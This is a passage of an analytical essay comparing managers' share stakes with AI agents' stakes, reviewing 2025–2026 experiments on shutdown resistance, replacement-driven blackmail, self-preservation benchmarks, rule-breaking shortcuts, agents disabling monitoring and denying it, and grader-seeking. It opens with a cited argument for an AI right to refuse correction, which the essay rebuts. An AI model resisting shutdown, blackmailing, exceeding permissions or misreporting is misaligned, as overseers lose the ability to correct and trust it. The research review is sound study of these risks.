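*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems should have a right to protection from any outside interference they have not consented to. It reasons that coerced systems learn to fake agreement with human values while planning a takeover. The DeAngelos similarly conjectured that managers whose jobs are safe have less need to make themselves hard to replace. But a right to refuse correction corresponds to a share's voting rights, not its claim on profits. It would protect an agent whose goals had turned out bad as fully as one whose goals were good.

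### When a threshold produces a hump

A threshold for resistance would not by itself produce the hump that Morck and colleagues found, because value must also rise before it falls. If a stake brought no benefits, the value of an agent's work to people would be level up to the threshold and lower beyond it.

Suppose that resisted corrections cost people 10 on average once s passes 0.4. These are the changes in value compared with an agent that has no stake, under three invented assumptions about the benefit:

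| Benefit of the stake | s = 0.2 | Just below 0.4 | Just above 0.4 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Grows steadily to 30 | +6 | +12 | +2 | +20 |
| Reaches 12 at s = 0.2, then stops | +12 | +12 | +2 | +2 |

If the benefit of a larger stake is steady, value rises, falls and rises again as the stake grows, which matches the 1988 pattern. If the benefit runs out early, value rises, levels off and then drops, and if there is no benefit, the drop is the only change.

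Giving an AI agent a stake should bring some benefit. An agent whose reward depends only on today's tests may write code that passes them and breaks next month, and a reward for later results would discourage this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* explains a more general reason from economists' work on incomplete contracts. When a contract can't cover every situation, joint profit is highest if property rights go to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most.

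Removing a stake can also make an agent less useful. Thorstad discusses agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes a motive for resisting shutdown. In a simple coin-collecting game, agents can press a button to get more time. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects more coins, but an agent trained this way presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring.

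Share ownership aligns managers partly by discouraging them from slacking or spending company money on perks such as jets. An AI agent may lack such temptations unless training gives it competing aims. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot has no inherent conflict of interest with people, and that conflict arises because nobody can specify the right reward for every situation. A reward based on long-term results may be as badly specified as one based on current tests. If so, giving it more weight would make the agent worse even before it began to resist correction.

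Comparing existing agents would raise the same endogeneity problem as comparing companies. Developers would probably give the largest stakes to the agents they trusted most, so those agents might perform well for reasons unrelated to their stakes. But developers can give different stakes to identical copies of one agent, which is impossible with managers.

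## What experiments and incidents show about AI agents and correction, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, researchers have run many tests in which somebody tries to shut down, replace or restrict an AI agent. Most use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools that let them run commands or send emails. A test bears on the argument about growing stakes only if it changes how much weight the agent puts on an outcome, how much the agent would lose by being corrected, or how much power it has to resist. Some of the best-known results come from changing only the wording of the instructions.

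### A shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that switched the model off. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still answered later problems, for example because it had disabled the script. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

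Clearer instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task. It dropped to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". The models had the same task and the same access to the script throughout, so this part of the experiment did not vary their stake or their power. Thorstad adds that resisting did no real harm here, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the remaining problem.

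Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models were probably unsure which instruction to follow. A model cannot both finish a list of problems and accept a shutdown that prevents it from finishing. The researchers ran a similar test on o3, o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt explained that shutdown took priority and how to comply, all three models complied every time.

That result alone doesn't rule out self-preservation, since a model might prefer to keep running and still obey a clear order. Two other versions of the test separate the explanations better. In one, the team kept the clear instructions but said they would wipe the model and install a newer one, and compliance stayed at 100%. In the other, they went back to the unclear instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had handed in its answers. All three models again complied every time,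 although a model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist as before.

However, an unfinished task also gives an agent a stake in avoiding correction. The threshold model assumes only an outcome that correction would spoil, not a desire to survive, and letting the agent finish first removes that stake. The DeepMind results are therefore evidence against a survival drive in these three AI models, but they are consistent with an agent resisting correction because it would leave the task unfinished. The remedy also depends on somebody foreseeing the conflict and ranking the instructions in advance.

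What happens to the model afterwards may still matter when the instructions are ambiguous. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SurvAIval*, Schlatter's team found modestly more sabotage when it told models they would never run again, but only among models that already resisted.

### Replacement by a system with the same priorities

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which models act against the organisation they work for. In its best-known scenario, a model could learn from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Anthropic's own model, Claude 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a more extreme scenario from the study, in which an executive was trapped in a room running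 out of oxygen and the model often failed to report the emergency.

Anthropic tested separately whether a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans could cause harmful behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report that either was enough. For instance, models leaked confidential documents when they faced only a conflict over goals.

The version without a goal conflict bears most directly on stakes. Anthropic gave the model no explicit goal, and according to the emails, its successor had the same priorities and performed better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. An agent that put weight only on the company's results should have accepted replacement, because the successor would improve them. Either these models put some weight on their own continuation, or they misjudged the successor.

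The models' written reasoning supports both explanations. Some models called self-preservation critical. Others doubted that the successor shared their priorities, or assumed that their own shutdown would be bad for the company, much like a manager who expects any successor to ruin the firm. Anthropic could not tell how much each kind of reasoning contributed. The model's power came from knowing about the affair, and it had that knowledge with or without a goal conflict, so the comparison does not measure how power affects resistance.

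The scenario may also have steered the models towards blackmail. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, calls the evidence for self-preservation weak. It points out that Anthropic tested 16 models but left harmful action as the only way to protect the goal, so a model might just have been solving the problem it was given.

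The results are also harder to interpret because the models may not have believed the story. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it described the events as real, compared with 6.5% when it called them a test. This could mean that tests understate how models would behave in real situations. But the two beliefs were not randomly assigned, and the runs may have differed in other ways.

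### How much the agent stands to lose

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 current models on 142 scenarios in which a simulated person handed an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or report its own fault. The agent acted through simulated tools. They counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own correction as self-preservation, even if the agent protested and then complied. Agents did this in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those runs, the step the person needed never happened.

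In twelve scenarios, the researchers changed one condition at a time. How much the agent would lose had the largest effect. Agents facing permanent deletion blocked the correction in 24% of runs, compared with 12% for agents facing a restricted mode that kept their settings and data. This resembles the threshold model's prediction that an agent resists less if it keeps part of its stake, but testing two levels of loss can't show where a threshold lies. The effect also varied greatly between models. Facing restricted mode instead of deletion cut the blocking rate by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and hardly changed it for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

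The drop came from cases in which agents cited their own fate, which fell from 10% of all runs to 3%, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios in which the agent faces the same decision but someone or something else is harmed. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent undermined the task.

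| What the agent had to do | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | Detector will monitor the agent itself: 21% | Detector will monitor another agent or a person: 7% |
| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to its replacement and deletion: 24% | The score has no such consequence: 5% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | Memory holds the only copy of a clinic's notes: 54% | Memory holds no such notes: 10% |
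| Carry out a cost cut | The cut removes the agent: 51% | The cut removes an ordinary tool: 64% |

The first two pairs suggest that some agents act to protect themselves. In the other two, concern for a clinic's records or an ordinary tool produced at least as much resistance. Some of this resistance may also be right, such as hesitating to destroy the only copy of a clinic's notes.

Two other changes affected the agent's power more than its stake, and both reduced the number of blocked corrections. One gave the agent less freedom over how it worked. The other made the correction happen automatically unless the agent interfered. With automatic correction, agents showed self-preservation slightly more often, in 35% of runs instead of 30%, but they stopped the correction in fewer than half of those runs, compared with 82% when it needed their cooperation. Similarly, a manager can block a dismissal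 more easily when it needs the manager's signature than when the board can act alone.

Agents resisted most often, in 69% of runs, when they had to give up access or computing capacity. This result comes closest to testing whether an agent's holdings affect its resistance, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare agents that had a lot to give up with agents that had little. No agent's power to resist grew with its stake, whereas a manager gains such power by acquiring more shares.

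### Pressure in ordinary work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found much less misbehaviour in more ordinary technical work. They gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited, such as taking another team's budget or disabling a machine's shutdown controls. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these.

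The agents took four shortcuts in 210 runs whether or not they were told that success was critical. Adding a threat to the agent's existence lowered the number to three. Blocking the official procedure raised it from 4 to 37. In one case with the procedure blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would settle the matter later. GPT-5.5, facing the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

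These results suggest that agents break rules when doing so is useful, and that stern wording has little effect. They are weaker evidence about the effect of stakes, because calling a task critical may not change how much weight a model puts on it, and because shortcuts were rare to begin with. Even if the warning had doubled the underlying rate from 4 to 8 in 210, the researchers would have seen four or fewer shortcuts about one time in ten.

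OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The company suggested harmless over-persistence as a possible cause but had no satisfying explanation, so it is unknown whether any kind of stake played a part.

### Tests by degrees

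Researchers need more than two penalty levels to find a threshold. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used eleven, from 0 to 10, in *Beyond Mimicry*. They asked eight models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and gave them that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion, human oversight or reduced computing capacity. A sixth version offered free time for choosing 2. Each model faced each choice 50 times.

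A model that weighs points against penalties should choose 3 while the penalty is mild and switch once it becomes severe enough, as some models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimated switching point was about 0.5 for shutdown and 8.5 for oversight, so it switched at a much milder level of shutdown than of oversight. For deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched at 4.5, while Claude Opus 4.1 avoided any deletion. But 26 of the 48 combinations of model and category showed no meaningful trade-off, and only five showed a strong and consistent one.

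The researchers also varied the time horizon, including by telling the models that this was the final round, which left no future points to protect. If the models had avoided shutdown only to keep scoring, they should then have stopped avoiding it, but the results did not consistently fit that explanation. The game measures preference rather than resistance, because a model that gives up a point to avoid oversight has not interfered with anyone.

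Another approach is to vary how much better the successor is. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Matteo Migliarini and colleagues asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with another, and varied which of the two the model was supposed to be. According to Zhang and colleagues, models favoured themselves most when the successor was only slightly better. This resembles a manager who leaves willingly once the gain from replacement outweighs the value of the job.

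Training can also give a model a personal stake in continuing to run. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training one version of a model on answers in which it had such a stake, and another on similar answers without it. In conversations of up to eight turns that raised shutdown or replacement, the version with the stake showed the strongest self-preservation. As a university help-desk assistant, for example, it recommended keeping itself available during an account migration, even though the user had repeatedly asked only for a short incident note.

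Training changes the stake more directly than a warning in a prompt does. But the training answers argued that the AI should keep running, so it may have learned to repeat the argument without acquiring a goal. The comparison also concerns the AI's stake in its own survival, whereas the threshold model starts from a stake in an outcome.

### Whose approval a reward teaches a model to seek

Developers who want to give an agent a stake through its reward need to know what the agent will learn to aim for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this by examining whether versions of o3 sided with the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, or with the people the model was supposed to serve. OpenAI had saved these versions at different points in a training run without safety training.

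They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares that broke it:

| Saved version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
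|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which models could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The tendency to follow the grader's preference also grew for harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, though the increase was weaker or uncertain in some tests. Prior training to cheat had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

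If a developer rewards a coding agent for software that still works in a year, the agent may therefore end up with a stake in next year's score instead of the software. Such an agent might accept correction readily if it expected the grader to reward that, just as the late version of o3 broke fewer promises than the early one when the grader seemed to favor honesty. But it would also have a reason to resist any correction that ended the scoring or made the grader stricter.

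Højmark and colleagues did not test either prediction. They changed what the model believed would earn a reward, not the size of the reward or the model's power. Their method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid retraining.

Reasoning about evading shutdown, deception and similar behaviour can become less common as a model is trained further. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, put 76 questions about these behaviours to 16 saved versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The share of answers with such reasoning was 25.0% in the earliest version and 38.2% just before reinforcement learning, the stage at which rewards shape the model. It peaked at 46.1% early in that stage and ended at 11.8%.

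This curve resembles the 1988 one only in that it rises and then falls. It plots unwanted answers at different points in training, while the ownership studies plotted firm value against the size of a stake. The peak is also uncertain, because the two automated judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at that point.

### The rise and the fall

For an AI agent to follow the pattern Morck and colleagues found, increasing its stake must first improve its work and then make it resist useful corrections. Researchers have partly tested the second step. Agents resisted more often when they had more to lose from correction, at least in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, and some models in the points game switched their choice at a particular penalty level. But none of these experiments gradually raised an agent's stake in an outcome and recorded the level at which it began to resist.

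None of the experiments tested whether a larger stake improves an agent's work. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues came closest, because they recorded whether agents finished their tasks as well as whether they broke the rules. But when the official procedure was open, agents finished 98.9% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement. Any benefit from caring about distant results would also be hard to see in tasks that end within minutes or hours.

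The link between an agent's stake and its power is also untested. A manager gets more votes by owning more shares, but agents in these experiments had whatever tools the scenario gave them. The 2026 evidence review notes that the main studies of self-preservation did not test whether agents acquire resources or act long in advance to prevent a correction.

Developers could test both parts of the pattern, the rise in value and the later fall, in one experiment. They could train copies of one agent to give different weights, perhaps five, to how well its software performs later, and let half of the copies at each weight block an update. Comparing software quality across the weights would test whether a larger stake improves the work, and counting the useful updates each group blocked would test whether it also leads to entrenchment. Comparing copies that can block updates with copies that can't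 would separate the effect of the agent's stake from the effect of its power, as dual-class shares separate cash-flow rights from votes.
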